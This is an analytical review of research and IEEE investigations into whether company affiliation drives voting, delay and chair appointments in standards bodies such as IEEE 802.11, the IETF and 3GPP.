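*Competition–cooperation interplay during multifirm technology coordination* (Ranganathan, Ghosh and Rosenkopf, 2018), a follow-up on the same subcommittees, examined what happened before the ballots. It used software to count positive and negative words in 31,406 e-mails from representatives of 115 companies. Companies whose patents overlapped heavily with other members' wrote more warmly about a standard if they sold into crowded markets, and less warmly if they offered a wide range of complementary products. Each effect was about a quarter of a standard deviation.

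Ranganathan and colleagues then measured agreement in 254 ballots by how concentrated the votes were in a single category, so a unanimous no would score as highly as a unanimous yes. Agreement was higher when the companies differed widely in their influence and in their experience of large alliances, perhaps because a few well-connected companies could broker a deal. This held only for ballots that followed relatively tense discussion.

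The e-mail analysis assumes that an engineer's tone reflects her company's interests. Ranganathan and colleagues call this assumption reasonable, but it is the point in dispute. Counting words is also a crude way to judge tone in technical e-mail, because an engineer who reports an error or a failure may be trying to help.

Neither study can show whether colleagues vote together, because each company had only one vote. Both show that a company's commercial position predicts how it votes, but not whether its delegate is following orders or sincerely agrees.

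### Two alliances and a 75% threshold

Individuals hold the votes at IEEE, but its best-known deadlock still looked like a contest between companies. In 2005 the 802.11 working group had to choose a technology for 802.11n, a faster generation of Wi-Fi. Griffith (2005) reported in *802.11n Standard Stalls Again* that two alliances had absorbed almost all the competing proposals. Atheros, Agere, Intel and Qualcomm backed TGn Sync, while Texas Instruments, Motorola, Broadcom and Airgo Networks backed the rival WWiSE. Both proposals used several antennas at once. TGn Sync wanted every device to support 40 MHz channels, while WWiSE wanted 20 MHz channels with more antennas, partly because Europe and Japan did not then permit the wider channels.

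A proposal needed 75% of the vote to become the basis of the standard. TGn Sync won 56% in March 2005 and 49% in May, and after the second failure the contest had to start again. Each side had far more than the quarter of the votes it needed to block the other. The totals do not show whether voters changed their minds between the two meetings or whether different people attended.

This resembles the war of attrition that Farrell and Simcoe modelled. Airgo had developed much of the multiple-antenna technology and was already selling chips based on it, so it had a vested interest in the outcome. But engineers could also reasonably disagree on technical grounds about how much weight to give to foreign regulations, and the vote might still have split almost evenly if everyone had followed their own judgement. The contest looks corporate because the two opinions matched two lists of companies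 so closely, though without a roll call nobody can say how many engineers voted against their employer's side.

The sides then formed a joint group to merge their proposals. Some of the companies, including Cisco and Broadcom, also met outside IEEE in an alliance called EWC, which had more than twenty other members. A member affiliated with Qualcomm later complained that it was pointless to offer the task group an alternative once EWC had settled something, because the alliance's companies had so many voters.

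### Filling the room

That complaint surfaced in 2008, during an inquiry into another complaint. Bob O'Hara, a long-standing member, had accused Broadcom's staff of voting as a bloc in two of 802.11's task groups. He also described a wider habit of voters arriving in the closing minutes of a discussion, voting and leaving. Kraemer, 802.11's newly elected chair, reported on the matter in *Investigation of Allegation of Dominance in 802.11*. He worked for Marvell, another chipmaker, and disclosed that Marvell and his previous employer had both been publicly named as members of EWC.

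Members of the 802.11n task group disagreed about Wi-Fi transmissions that older devices mistook for radar. Those who wanted to change the draft were mostly from Cisco, and their opponents were often from Broadcom. Two informal polls split 26 to 27 and 28 to 25. The attendance system listed 11 of the 66 voting members in the session as affiliated with Broadcom. Kraemer pointed out that a sixth of the voters could not account for an even split.

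A better test is whether the bloc changed the result. Even if all 11 had voted no, removing them would have left the proposals with 62% and 67% support, still short of the 75% needed. Kraemer's conclusion therefore holds for these polls as far as the records show, but the records are poor. The system listed 134 people as attending, while the secretary counted 83 in the room.

The evidence from the other task group, 802.11v, is less reassuring. Its chair, Dorothy Stanley, could not tell which vote O'Hara meant, but she found a motion that had failed by 17 to 16 after people from Broadcom argued against it. She reasoned correctly that defeating it did not require a bloc of 12, since six noes would have been enough. But O'Hara had alleged that 12 Broadcom voters were present. If all 12 voted no, the motion would have passed by 17 to 4 without them, and by 17 to 5 if their votes had counted as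 one. Nobody recorded the voters' names, so it is impossible to check how the Broadcom people voted.

Jason Trachewsky of Broadcom said crowded rooms had an innocent explanation. Several 802.11 meetings run in parallel, so a large company sends enough people to cover them all, and they move between rooms as topics interest them. That could be true, and so could O'Hara's concern that colleagues used e-mail and instant messages to gather in a room before an important vote.

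Kraemer found no breach of any specific rule and recommended training for chairs. He and O'Hara discussed remedies such as closing the doors before a vote. One chair, John Lemon, sometimes took two votes, one by individual and one by company, and continued the discussion if the results differed. Taking both votes would also be an easy way to measure how much affiliation matters, because comparing the results would show each time whether the number of staff each company had in the room decided the outcome.

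### Huawei's votes in task group ai

Task group "ai" was working on faster connection to Wi-Fi networks when Dan Harkins, a member, alleged that Huawei had repeatedly brought large numbers of voters to block motions or push them through. *Report on investigation of a dominance allegation in TGai* (Stephens and Gilb, 2016) recounted the recorded votes in two ways, once with all of Huawei's votes as a single vote and once with one vote for each company. The table gives the results for and against, leaving out abstentions. A motion needed 75% to pass.

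| Motion | As cast | Huawei's votes counted as one | One vote per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015: remove a feature for staggering connections | 8–10, failed | 8–3 (73%), fails | 7–3 (70%), fails |
| May 2016: simplify the description of connection states | 19–11, failed | 19–2 (90%), passes | 16–5 (76%), passes |
| May 2016: replace the encryption method | 6–4, failed | 2–4 (33%), fails | Fails |
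| May 2016: add a second encryption method | 6–8, failed | 3–8 (27%), fails | Fails |

Only one of the four outcomes depended on the number of Huawei voters. In that case the group later adopted, without opposition, a text with much the same effect that a Huawei employee had co-written. Stephens and Gilb therefore thought that the alleged behaviour might have delayed the change but had not prevented it. Harkins had counted two companies against the first motion instead of three, and on his figures it would have passed under company voting.

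The same votes also show whether Huawei's staff voted alike. On the November 2015 motion, eight of them voted no, two abstained and none voted yes. Everyone else in the room split eight to two in favour, with five abstentions. If the yes and no votes had been distributed at random among the voters, the chance of all eight Huawei votes being noes would have been about one in a thousand. No Huawei employee voted against a colleague on the other three motions either.

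This is strong evidence of bloc voting in these meetings, but it doesn't show how common the practice is, since Harkins chose two of the motions because they looked suspicious. It also doesn't show whether colleagues shared a view or followed instructions.

Stephens and Gilb wrote that employees who nearly always vote the same way because they "understand the issue from the same perspective" may appear to dominate, but are still acting as individual experts. Dominance requires the company to instruct or coerce its staff in a way that affects the outcome. If an employee follows instructions on a vote that would have gone the same way anyway, the employee has broken the rule on individual judgement, but the company has not dominated the group.

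To find out which had happened, Stephens and Gilb interviewed all 16 Huawei affiliates who had taken part in any of three motions. All of them said that they had acted independently and without coercion. But Stephens and Gilb judged that seven had voted at least once without enough expertise, because they could not give a reason that made sense. Some had voted "to support the department". The investigators found no evidence of dominance and proposed that the chair speak informally to Huawei's staff about what acting as an individual means.

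The denials are weak evidence because an employee who had received instructions would have had to admit breaking the rules, and the chair of the working group, who would have heard the admission, worked for Intel. Stephens declared that he had no conflict of interest, although he also disclosed that he was a co-author of the proposal in the second motion. The remark about supporting the department carries more weight because it went against the speaker's interest. It suggests a motive between honest agreement and instruction, namely loyalty or concern for one's career. The investigators' definition of dominance does not cover votes cast for that reason, although a company can benefit from them without telling its staff how to vote.

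The same investigation suggests that people behave differently when their votes are recorded. Before a vote in Geneva in July 2013, several Huawei employees entered the room, some of whom the task group's officers did not know. The group began recording votes after that session, and interviewees reported that obvious newcomers stopped arriving just before votes. Members who do not follow the work can abstain, and minutes from IEEE 802.11 (2025) include a reminder that lack of expertise is the only valid reason to do so.

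### A private group behind 802.11ax

A second complaint in 2016 ended differently. Graham Smith, an engineer at SR Technologies, had worked since 2013 on a way to let more devices transmit at once in crowded buildings. A Wi-Fi device listens before it transmits and waits if it hears another. Smith proposed raising the signal strength threshold at which a device waits, so that it would ignore weak signals from neighbouring networks. In 2015 the task group writing 802.11ax twice voted down his one-sentence proposals to allow such adjustments in principle. That September it accepted a related scheme, which tied the higher threshold to lower transmitting power, from a presentation listing 108 authors from 16 companies and other organisations.

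*802.11ax dominance complaint* (Stanley, Montemurro and Gilb, 2016) traced the scheme to a private industry group called DensiFi. It had no public website, and confidentiality agreements stopped several interviewees from discussing it. It met for three days before each 802.11 session to decide what to submit. Seven or eight of its companies could vote on submissions, while the others could only express an opinion. New members joined slowly, and some applicants never got in.

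Between March 2015 and March 2016, the task group rejected 3 of the 287 motions that came from DensiFi's members (1%) and 11 of the 52 that came from others (21%). DensiFi may have exploited its numbers, but its members settled their disagreements before submitting anything, so their proposals should have met fewer objections even from neutral voters. The figures also depend on a single interviewee's classification of the motions.

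Some proposals failed narrowly, with about 74% in favour. Smith's first proposal got 17 votes for and 6 against, and in March 2016 an outsiders' proposal on signalling got 40 for and 14 against. In May the same basic signalling idea passed without objection when a DensiFi company's staff presented it. These cases show how a minority can hold up an idea until its own side is ready, which is easier than pushing an unpopular one through.

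The task group recorded no votes by name until July 2016, so Stanley and colleagues estimated DensiFi's strength from attendance. About 105 of the 150 to 186 people at the September 2015 session that passed the scheme came from companies that appeared to belong to DensiFi. The researchers used the long author lists as a guide to membership, but these were also unreliable because some engineers stayed on them after changing jobs.

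That vote was 35 to 5, with 36 abstentions. Most of the 105 therefore either had no voting rights or did not vote for the scheme, which does not look like a disciplined bloc. However, interviewees described a pause before hands went up, as if people were waiting for a signal. They all denied that DensiFi or their employers had told them how to vote, but several described an implicit expectation that members would support whatever the group had agreed.

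Stanley and colleagues concluded that dominance had occurred because of DensiFi's limited openness, its secrecy and its share of the participants. They did not require proof of instruction. The two investigations applied different tests, although Gilb worked on both and they finished within weeks of each other. IEEE's definition of dominance does not mention instructions, so the 802.11ax team's test was closer to it. Under that test, the finding about Huawei might have been less clear-cut, since its staff could block a motion that most other voters supported.

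There were also technical reasons to prefer the rival scheme. Some members said that Smith's method would treat older devices unfairly and worsen service for those already at a disadvantage. The draft eventually allowed his method as one possible setting. The investigators accepted that the topic was difficult, but they thought DensiFi's members had probably agreed initially to exclude his method.

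Members who rejected the finding argued in comments to IEEE 802, the parent committee of 802.11, that nobody had coerced anyone and that some proposals with long author lists had failed. Both points are fair, but neither addresses the complaint that outsiders could not take part in the discussions that mattered.

### Counting a bloc as one vote

Investigators recommended in IEEE 802's *The 11ax dominance complaint* (2016) that everyone affiliated with a DensiFi member share a single vote on 802.11ax until the group met standards of good practice. IEEE 802's *Evidence of dominance notification from the 802 LMSC Sponsor* told the IEEE SA Standards Board that the IEEE 802 executive committee had found dominance and approved a remedy. Smith and the wireless company InterDigital were among those who appealed, calling the remedies fundamentally ineffective. The appeal failed, according to IEEE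 802 (2017), although the appeal officers noted that the board was open to requests for further action.

One reason to doubt the remedy is that it came late. The task group had finished the document setting out the main features of 802.11ax in May 2016, six months before IEEE 802 acted, so the single vote could affect only what came afterwards. By September 2016, an estimated 247 of the 400 people on 802.11's list of voters and near-voters worked for companies in the group. Merging them into one vote would also have left most decisions to the other 150 or so, and taken the vote away from many engineers who may have done nothing wrong.

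IEEE went further with 802.20, a working group on mobile broadband. In June 2006 the IEEE SA Standards Board suspended the group's work after complaints about possible dominance and a lack of transparency. The group resumed after a reorganisation, and in 2007 it changed to company voting, in which each company has one vote. Companies then gain no advantage from sending more staff, but the voting record no longer shows whether a company's engineers disagree. O'Hara, despite his complaint about Broadcom, did not want 802.11 to make this change.

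### What a roll call leaves out

The IEEE investigations covered a few motions that had drawn complaints, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often colleagues vote together. A statistical study could use 802.11's published list of members and affiliations and the named votes in its minutes. It would need to compare pairs of colleagues with pairs of engineers from different companies that sell similar products, because rivals with the same interests may agree just as often. It would also need to include motions that drew no complaints.

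Even a careful study would have a biased sample, because the 802.11 groups recorded names mainly when somebody asked for it, usually because a vote was controversial. In 802.11ax, about 96% of motions passed by the investigators' count, most of them without objection and so without a vote on which colleagues could split. An engineer who disagrees with her employer can also abstain or stay out of the room. The two Huawei employees who abstained in November 2015 may have disagreed with their employer, or they may have known little about the feature.

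Participants have usually done most of their bargaining by the time of a vote. The 802.11n alliances merged their proposals outside the ballot, and DensiFi's companies settled their differences days before the rest of the task group saw a text. At INCITS, a company could vote no to get a clause changed and then switch to yes, so a vote could be a way to bargain as well as a judgment on the text. A unanimous result may therefore follow either a fair compromise among independent engineers or a private deal between a few large companies, and the tally alone cannot distinguish them.

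## Drafts, committee chairs and job changes

Standards bodies keep other records besides votes. The IETF publicly archives its drafts and mailing lists, and both the IETF and 3GPP publish who attended and chaired their meetings. Researchers have used these records to study whether drafts take longer when companies have money at stake, whether readers favour well-known authors, and whether committees get chairs with the most experience or with the most powerful employers. This evidence is indirect, since none of the researchers saw an engineer receive an instruction from an employer, but it covers thousands of documents and people, far more than the IEEE investigations did.

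### Why high stakes can slow a committee

About half of the IETF's participants worked in the private sector in 1993, and more than 80% did by 2001. Standards also took longer to finish. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012), Simcoe asked whether the growth in private-sector participation had caused the slowdown.

In his model, unlike the war of attrition he developed with Farrell, the proposals can change. In each round, every sponsor produces a new version and keeps it if it beats the last one. The sponsor with the best version offers it as the standard and needs all the others to agree. The offer can include concessions, such as a cheap patent licence or a change to the text. Everybody benefits from a better standard, but, as in the earlier model, the winner gains more.

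Some delay is useful in this model, because the technology improves while the sponsors argue. The delay becomes excessive if winning brings a private benefit and concessions hurt the winner more than they help the losers. If the winner could pay the losers in cash, the sponsors would stop arguing at the best time for the group. Standards bodies often limit such payments, partly for fear of competition law.

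A small example shows how the model can produce a better standard that is worth less. Suppose that there are two sponsors, that each new version is equally likely to have any quality between 0 and 1, and that a delay of one round costs a tenth of the standard's value. Taking part is free and concessions are impossible. The winner receives a bonus, ω, on top of the standard's quality. A sponsor accepts its rival's proposal if the quality is at least q*, the point at which accepting is worth as much as carrying on:

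$$q^*=0.9\left[\int_{q^*}^{1}\left(x+\frac{\omega}{2}\right)2x\,dx+(q^*)^3\right]$$

The integral covers rounds in which the better of the two versions is good enough, and each sponsor has an even chance of the bonus. The last term covers rounds in which neither is. Without a bonus, the sponsors accept any version with a quality above about 0.71. They need two rounds on average, and the standard's average quality is 0.86. With a bonus of 0.4, they wait for a quality of 0.83, which takes 3.2 rounds on average and raises the standard's average quality to 0.92. After discounting for delay, however, the standard is worth 0.75 to its users with the bonus and 0.78 without it.

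### Standards compared with documents nobody has to follow

Simply comparing company participation with delay would be unreliable, because companies may happen to join the groups with the hardest problems. Simcoe therefore used a second kind of IETF document as a control. A working group can publish a finished draft as a standard, which specifies what developers' products must do, or as a nonstandard, which provides information or describes an experiment and carries no endorsement. One nonstandard catalogued the harm that products cause when they fail to follow a protocol.

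Standards and documents that nobody has to follow go through the same process, often in the same working group, so a slow chair or a backlog of reviews delays both equally. But a company loses little from a document it dislikes if nobody has to follow it. For each kind, Simcoe measured how the time between the first and last versions changed as more company staff took part. He attributed the difference between the two kinds to conflict over standards.

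He measured company participation as the share of e-mail domains on a group's mailing list that belonged to commercial organisations (mostly .com and .net addresses) in the year before a draft appeared, and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. The sample contained 2,601 drafts from 249 working groups, all submitted between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. On average, a standard took 774 days and a nonstandard took 595.

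In the main estimate, based on 773 standards and 393 nonstandards, each extra percentage point of company participation added 7.8 days to a standard relative to a nonstandard. Company participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies an extra delay of nearly eight months. The margin of error runs from about four months to eleven. Simcoe also made the comparison in several other ways:

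| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point | Extra days for 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| All published standards and nonstandards | 7.8 | 234 |
| Only standards and nonstandards with similar characteristics | 6.8 | 204 |
| Only documents from the same working group | 5.4 | 162 |
| Corrected for drafts that changed type during review | 12.3 | 369 |
| Standards alone, without the control | 4.2 | 126 |

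The link between company participation and slower standards looks solid, because even the lowest estimate implies a delay of about four months. The figure of eight months is less certain. In the main estimate, nonstandards became 3.3 days faster with each extra point of company participation, and this accounts for about two-fifths of the 7.8 days. Including those 3.3 days makes sense if paid staff speed up routine work, because standards would then have become faster too if nobody had fought over them.

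The largest estimate, which is also the least precise, tries to allow for authors who avoided a dispute by turning a standard into a nonstandard. Simcoe inferred their original intention by counting words in the first version, such as "must" and "should", that the IETF reserves for requirements.

### Whose interests caused the delay?

The delay was greatest where companies had the most to lose. Simcoe's estimates by technical area ranged from about −1 to 12 extra days per point. The highest were for applications and for the transport of data between computers, where companies were launching new products. In one working group on instant messaging, Microsoft and AOL submitted proposals while their products were competing for the same users. Commercial participation made less difference for routing protocols, which were older and more settled.

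This supports the view that employers influence the positions engineers take. If engineers judged every draft purely as individuals, their employers' stakes should make little difference to how long they argue. Of the four explanations for why colleagues agree, career incentives and instructions from employers fit this pattern best.

Other explanations are possible. An engineer who has spent three years building a product around a protocol may sincerely think it is the best one. Participants may also check a standard more carefully when millions of devices will depend on it. Comparing standards with nonstandards cannot remove that effect, because optional documents don't need such care. Simcoe's data show how long a draft took, but not who objected or why.

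In the main estimate, standards with authors from universities or non-profit organisations took about five months longer, relative to nonstandards, than those by company authors. Simcoe suggests that large companies can trade support across several committees, while an academic who works on one or two standards has little to offer. If so, some company drafts moved quickly because of the kind of bargain that Resnick thought a chair should reject. But academics may also have had less time to revise their drafts, or may have submitted them at an earlier stage. Comparing drafts within the same working group cut the difference to three months, a gap that could be due to chance.

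### Delay and technical merit

Simcoe did not measure whether the slower standards were worse. In his model, conflict improves the chosen technology if concessions are difficult for non-technical reasons, such as a ban on payments. If they are difficult because each compromise makes the design clumsier, quality may not improve.

Earlier versions of his paper looked at how often later work cited each document. Standards that took longer received more citations, while nonstandards showed no such pattern. This is weak evidence that the delay was useful, since an important standard probably attracts both more argument and more citations.

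Patents are more direct evidence of technical merit. When a standard requires a patented method, everyone who follows the standard needs a licence, so the owner can profit from a method that adds very little. In *Just-in-time patents and the development of standards*, Kang and Bekkers (2015) describe mobile telecommunications companies that apply for a patent of low technical merit just before a standards meeting, then send the inventor to negotiate the method into the standard.

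This fits the explanation based on company interests better than anything in Simcoe's data does, because the inventor arrives with a specific commercial task. The timing alone is weaker evidence. A company has good reason to file before it shows any invention to its rivals, because disclosure can prevent it from getting a patent later. Filings would therefore cluster before meetings even if all the engineers were honest and their inventions excellent.

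The finding of low merit therefore matters more than the dates, but merit is hard to measure. Citations by later patents are a common measure, but a minor invention can still be the right choice for a standard. For example, two radios may need to agree on the order in which they send data, and any sensible order will do. A patent on one such order would have little merit, but a standard that used it would work well. Users would still pay for a licence, so the practice may do more to raise the price of a standard than to lower its technical quality.

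### The name on the draft

People may also judge a draft by its author, despite the IETF's emphasis on technical argument. An accident in its e-mail system made it possible to test this. For a time, the e-mails announcing new drafts replaced authors' names with "et al." when there were unusually many drafts. Whether readers saw a well-known name therefore depended on the number of new drafts that day rather than on the draft itself.

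Simcoe and Waguespack (2011), in *Status, Quality, and Attention*, compared the effects of hiding well-known and lesser-known authors' names in the e-mails. They concluded that seeing the names could explain up to three-quarters of the gap in publication rates between the two groups. Drafts by well-known authors also drew more discussion on the mailing lists. The effect of seeing the names disappeared for drafts that had already passed an initial screening and received closer scrutiny than usual.

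The study supports the individual reading in one sense, because the advantage belonged to particular people. It gives less support to the idea that only arguments count. Busy participants seem to choose what to read by looking for familiar names, and a draft that nobody reads will not progress far. Well-known authors then receive feedback that helps them improve their drafts, so a small initial advantage can grow.

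Someone who recognises a senior engineer from a large router company may read her draft because of her past work or because her company is likely to build what the draft describes. Hiding her name hides both her past work and her employer, so the experiment cannot show whether a well-known engineer would lose her advantage on moving to a small firm.

### Who becomes a chair

Chairs have more influence than most authors. They run the discussion and, at the IETF, decide when a group has reached rough consensus. In *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, Baron and Kanevskaia (2021) asked whether people become chairs because of their personal attributes or their employer. The journal version appeared in 2023 as *Wearing multiple hats*.

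3GPP and the IETF choose working group chairs differently. At 3GPP, the members of a working group elect the chair by secret ballot for a two-year term. A candidate needs 71% of the votes in the first round and a letter of support from the member organisation she represents. At the IETF, senior officials called area directors appoint the chairs, who do not need a company's endorsement.

Baron and Kanevskaia collected 310,685 attendance records for 43,209 people, from 1994 to 2019 for the IETF and from 1999 to 2019 for 3GPP. They also identified 1,286 chairs. They paid special attention to the five companies with the highest attendance (Cisco, Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia and Qualcomm) and to the top twenty. This table compares ordinary attendees with chairs between 2014 and 2017:

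| | 3GPP attendees | 3GPP chairs | IETF attendees | IETF chairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work for one of the top five companies | 25% | 45% | 15% | 32% |
| Work for one of the top twenty | 52% | 82% | 20% | 37% |
| Earlier meetings attended, on average | 57 | 113 | 11 | 33 |
| Patents in the field over the previous four years | 4.4 | 15.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| IETF documents written | – | – | 2 | 12 |

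Large companies are over-represented among chairs, but chairs also have much more experience than other participants. To separate the effects of company size and experience, Baron and Kanevskaia compared each new chair with the other people who had attended in the previous year. Each additional IETF meeting a person had attended in that year roughly tripled their odds of becoming a chair. At 3GPP, each additional meeting of the working group raised the odds by about 77%. Patents also raised the odds at 3GPP, and writing documents and posting to the group's mailing list raised them at the IETF.

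After allowing for these records, Baron and Kanevskaia found a remaining advantage for staff of the top five companies at the IETF but not at 3GPP. The contrast is less clear in the coefficients, because the top five also belong to the top twenty and the two effects have to be added together. With both effects included, the odds at the IETF were about 10% higher for someone from a top-five company than for an equally experienced person from a company outside the top twenty. They were about 70% higher when other features of the employer, such as its number of patents and its attendance, were also held constant.

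At 3GPP, the same calculations give odds about twice as high, or 25% higher with the employer's other features held constant. These estimates were not statistically significant, but they rest on only 110 appointments, compared with 585 at the IETF, so the sample may have been too small to detect an effect.

Employers also pay for much of what counts as an individual's record, which qualifies the emphasis on individual merit. An engineer sent to every meeting will soon look more experienced than a better engineer sent once a year. Baron and Kanevskaia accept that some of this experience comes from the employer, but they point out that engineers keep it when they leave.

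### When engineers change employer

Job changes help separate the effect of an employer from the effect of a person's abilities, which stay much the same after a move. Baron and Kanevskaia identified 5,250 moves by people who had attended meetings for at least two years both before and after changing employer. Joining a top-five company was associated with a higher chance of becoming a chair at the IETF, but they found no consistent effect at 3GPP.

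A company might hire someone because she is about to become a chair, in which case the new job would not be the cause of the appointment. Baron and Kanevskaia therefore looked separately at people who had not been individually recruited, but whose affiliation changed because one company had bought, sold or spun off another. Among 289 such people at the IETF, those who ended up at a top-five company became about 1.6 percentage points more likely to receive a chair in each period studied. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in twenty if there were no real effect. Among 254 people at 3GPP, the estimate was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

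The result is surprising because the IETF, unlike 3GPP, expects people to act as individuals. Baron and Kanevskaia suggest that 3GPP's rules limit the influence of large companies. A group's chair and vice-chair may not come from the same region, partner organisation or group of companies unless nobody else is available, and the same limit applies to their successors. The IETF has no such rule. The explanation is plausible, but Baron and Kanevskaia could not formally compare the size of the effects at the two bodies, which also differ in many other ways.

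The employer effect at the IETF could arise without favouritism, because area directors who ignored affiliations could still appoint many chairs from the same few employers. Chairing takes a lot of working time, and a company with a large stake in the internet's protocols is more likely to let its staff spend that time. Its ambitious employees may also volunteer more often because their managers value the position. The effect on outcomes may be similar to that of favouritism, but the remedy would be different. The IETF could pay independent chairs instead of policing its directors.

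Baron and Kanevskaia's paper discloses that Baron's research centre at Northwestern University has received money from Qualcomm and Intel, among other sponsors. Qualcomm is one of the five companies at issue. The results do not obviously favour it, and the paper describes the data and methods in enough detail for other researchers to check them.

### Influence that a company can hire

If an engineer's standing moves with her, a company can acquire it by hiring her. In *Social Capital for Hire?*, Dokko and Rosenkopf (2010) studied such hiring in wireless standards committees, treating a professional's contacts and reputation among other members as something her next employer can gain. This makes an engineer's personal influence harder to separate from her company's, because colleagues may respect her for her own work and her employer may have hired her for that respect.

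Huawei is an example of how this could work on a large scale. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023), a chapter that builds on the same data, reports that Huawei has recruited far more people with previous experience of standards bodies than any other company. It also became the first company to have the most attendees at 3GPP, the IETF and IEEE's Wi-Fi group in the same years. Because experience is the best predictor of becoming a chair, the chapter forecasts that Huawei will hold more of these posts in future.

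Huawei's share of chairs could therefore grow even if every chair were appointed on merit. The chapter notes that other large companies are also over-represented among chairs, and that Chinese participants as a whole make up a smaller share of chairs than of meeting attendees. Recruitment is also not evidence that the new staff follow the company's instructions. An engineer with an established reputation may be better able than a junior colleague to resist pressure from her manager, because she can find another job more easily.

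Studies that use companies as their unit of analysis cannot settle this. *Committee Composition and Networking in Standard Setting* (Bar and Leiponen, 2014) examines wireless telecommunications, and Baron and Kanevskaia group it with research on networks between firms. Such research can help explain which companies work together. But it treats contacts as the company's, so it can attribute to a firm contacts that belong to one of its engineers.

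The official record of an affiliation can be misleading after a job change. Under 3GPP's rules, a chair who moves to another company needs a letter of support from the new employer and the group's consensus to stay. 3GPP's list of officials shows that Georg Mayer, who chaired its group on services and system architecture, changed employer in August 2022 and continued his term until April 2023. The list still gives Huawei as the organisation he represented, with a note that this had not changed.

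There may have been a practical reason for that arrangement, such as avoiding a mid-term election, but researchers cannot assume that the company listed beside a chair's name is the chair's employer. Baron and Kanevskaia inferred each person's main employer from attendance lists and e-mail addresses, and they warn of errors in the timing of job changes. Such errors would probably make a real employer effect look smaller.

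### What chairs do for their employers

A company's employee may become chair without using the position for the company's benefit. In their 2021 paper, Baron and Kanevskaia examined only appointments, and they wrote that firmer conclusions would require evidence on how chairs behave in office. A chair could favour her employer by giving its drafts more time or by declaring consensus early. She could also treat its proposals more strictly to avoid accusations of bias.

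Complaints show that participants worry about the first possibility. *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* refers to numerous episodes in which participants accused a chair of favouring an employer's proposals. IETF members have challenged a chair's impartiality several times, but Baron and Kanevskaia report that the appeal bodies found no conflict of interest arising from affiliation. These decisions clear the chairs involved but do not show how chairs usually behave, because an appeal requires a complaint and a subtle bias in the order of an agenda might never prompt one.

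A convincing test would follow the same working group before and after a change of chair and compare how drafts from the old and new chairs' employers fared. Mergers would again be useful, because they can give a sitting chair a new employer without changing anything else about the group. The researcher would also need to measure the drafts' quality, since a company with an able chair probably has able authors too.

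Fewer studies of this kind cover national committees, which decide how countries vote on ISO/IEC standards. *Becoming a Chair in Standard-Setting Committees* (Wayoro, Parkouda and Nonguierma, 2025) uses Canadian data to examine whether gender affects who leads these committees. Similar data on chairs' employers would show whether large companies are as over-represented among national chairs as they are at 3GPP and the IETF.

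## What participants say about their own role

Researchers have used questionnaires and long interviews to ask some participants whom they thought they were speaking for, something that can't be learned from votes, drafts and appointments. The samples are mostly small and cannot show how common a motive is. But the answers describe things that archives don't record, such as how pressure reaches an engineer and what happens to someone who resists it.

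### Loyalty in the Wi-Fi group

In *Shaping Standards* (2010), Jakobs, of RWTH Aachen University, put 16 open-ended questions to people who had played an important part in developing the Wi-Fi standards. Jakobs does not give the number of replies and calls the findings a snapshot. Almost all the respondents had technical backgrounds and attended nearly every meeting, but few had worked on standards before.

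Most participants said that employees normally supported their company's proposals. One said, "if you work for a company, you are voting for their proposal". Jakobs points out that this need not conflict with individual voting, because the people who had developed a proposal often attended the meetings and wanted it to succeed.

Some answers are harder to reconcile with the idea that participants use their own judgement. One respondent wrote that people who did not represent their company's view tended not to appear at the next meeting. Another remembered an engineer who argued successfully against his own company and afterwards lost his job or left it (the respondent was not sure which). Colleagues who saw that happen would probably follow the company's view without being told to.

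One respondent told Jakobs about an IEEE 802 committee that had reached a stalemate over two companies' opposing technologies. The larger company then bought the smaller one, and the voters from the purchased company "now had a new affiliation and voted accordingly". The committee's members and the technology had not changed, and the new employer had not picked these voters for their opinions, so career concerns or instructions are the most likely explanations. However, this is one person's recollection, and it doesn't include the companies' names or a vote count. Other respondents gave Jakobs no clear picture of whether people changed their views when they changed jobs.

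Engineers also felt loyalty to the technology and to the group. One respondent described "very good people" who worked for the best possible standard regardless of their company's agenda. Several said members disliked giving any one company an advantage. If a company was already selling products based on its proposal, the group might change the design to deny it a head start. This offers some protection against capture, but it could also lower technical quality, because a design already in use has at least been tried in practice.

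### Tactics under individual voting

No company could reach the 75% threshold alone, so companies looked for allies. One respondent credited the success of 802.11b, an early version of Wi-Fi, to three companies, NCR, Aironet and Harris, which coordinated outside the official meetings. The alliances behind 802.11n and 802.11ax later coordinated in much the same way.

Some votes that looked independent were tactical. Respondents said that people occasionally voted against their own company to appear fair-minded. Others did so because only someone on the winning side could move to reconsider a decision. An employee who voted with the company's opponents could therefore ask the group to reopen the question later if they won. A researcher who counted every split among colleagues as a sign of independence would overestimate it.

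Jakobs concludes that individual membership makes little difference, partly because members of other standards bodies had given similar answers. In an earlier study of ISO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency that also writes standards, he and two colleagues found that many respondents thought having someone at the meeting to defend a proposal mattered more than having the better proposal. About a third of those from ISO said that individuals held the most power. But these were small studies of different bodies working on different technologies, so they are weak evidence that a voting rule has no effect.

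His advice to companies also seems to conflict with this conclusion. He tells them to teach their representatives the corporate strategy and warns that research engineers may push their own "brainchildren" instead. Companies would not need this advice if their engineers always followed that strategy.

Even engineers who follow their own judgement may know only part of the problem. Jakobs, in *How People and Stakeholders Shape Standards*, describes manufacturers and service providers as a filter between standards committees and the companies that use their products. Small firms, consumers and the general public have hardly any say. An engineer from a chipmaker may therefore vote for what she sincerely thinks users need, even though she has heard about users only from her own sales department.

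### Companies and the national voice

In 2001 and 2002, the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed standards managers and technical experts at manufacturing firms in five countries, and they used the results in their book *The New Global Rulers* (2011). In *Standards for global markets* (2010), they report that 87% of respondents from US firms and 95% of those from European firms expected more standards to be developed internationally. The vast majority of the Europeans thought that standards should be developed "first and foremost" at the international level, while the Americans were almost evenly split.

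Büthe and Mattli (2011) argue in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* that a country's influence on international standards depends on how well its institutions fit the international ones, and in particular on whether they can combine the interests of its stakeholders into a single voice. European institutions do this well for product standards and American ones for financial rules, so European interests tend to prevail in the first field and American interests in the second.

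If this is right, an engineer in a national delegation has to consider a third party besides herself and her employer. Her company also has a reason to accept a national compromise, because a united delegation is more likely to get its way. However, the survey covers what managers at these firms thought, not how their delegates behaved in committee.

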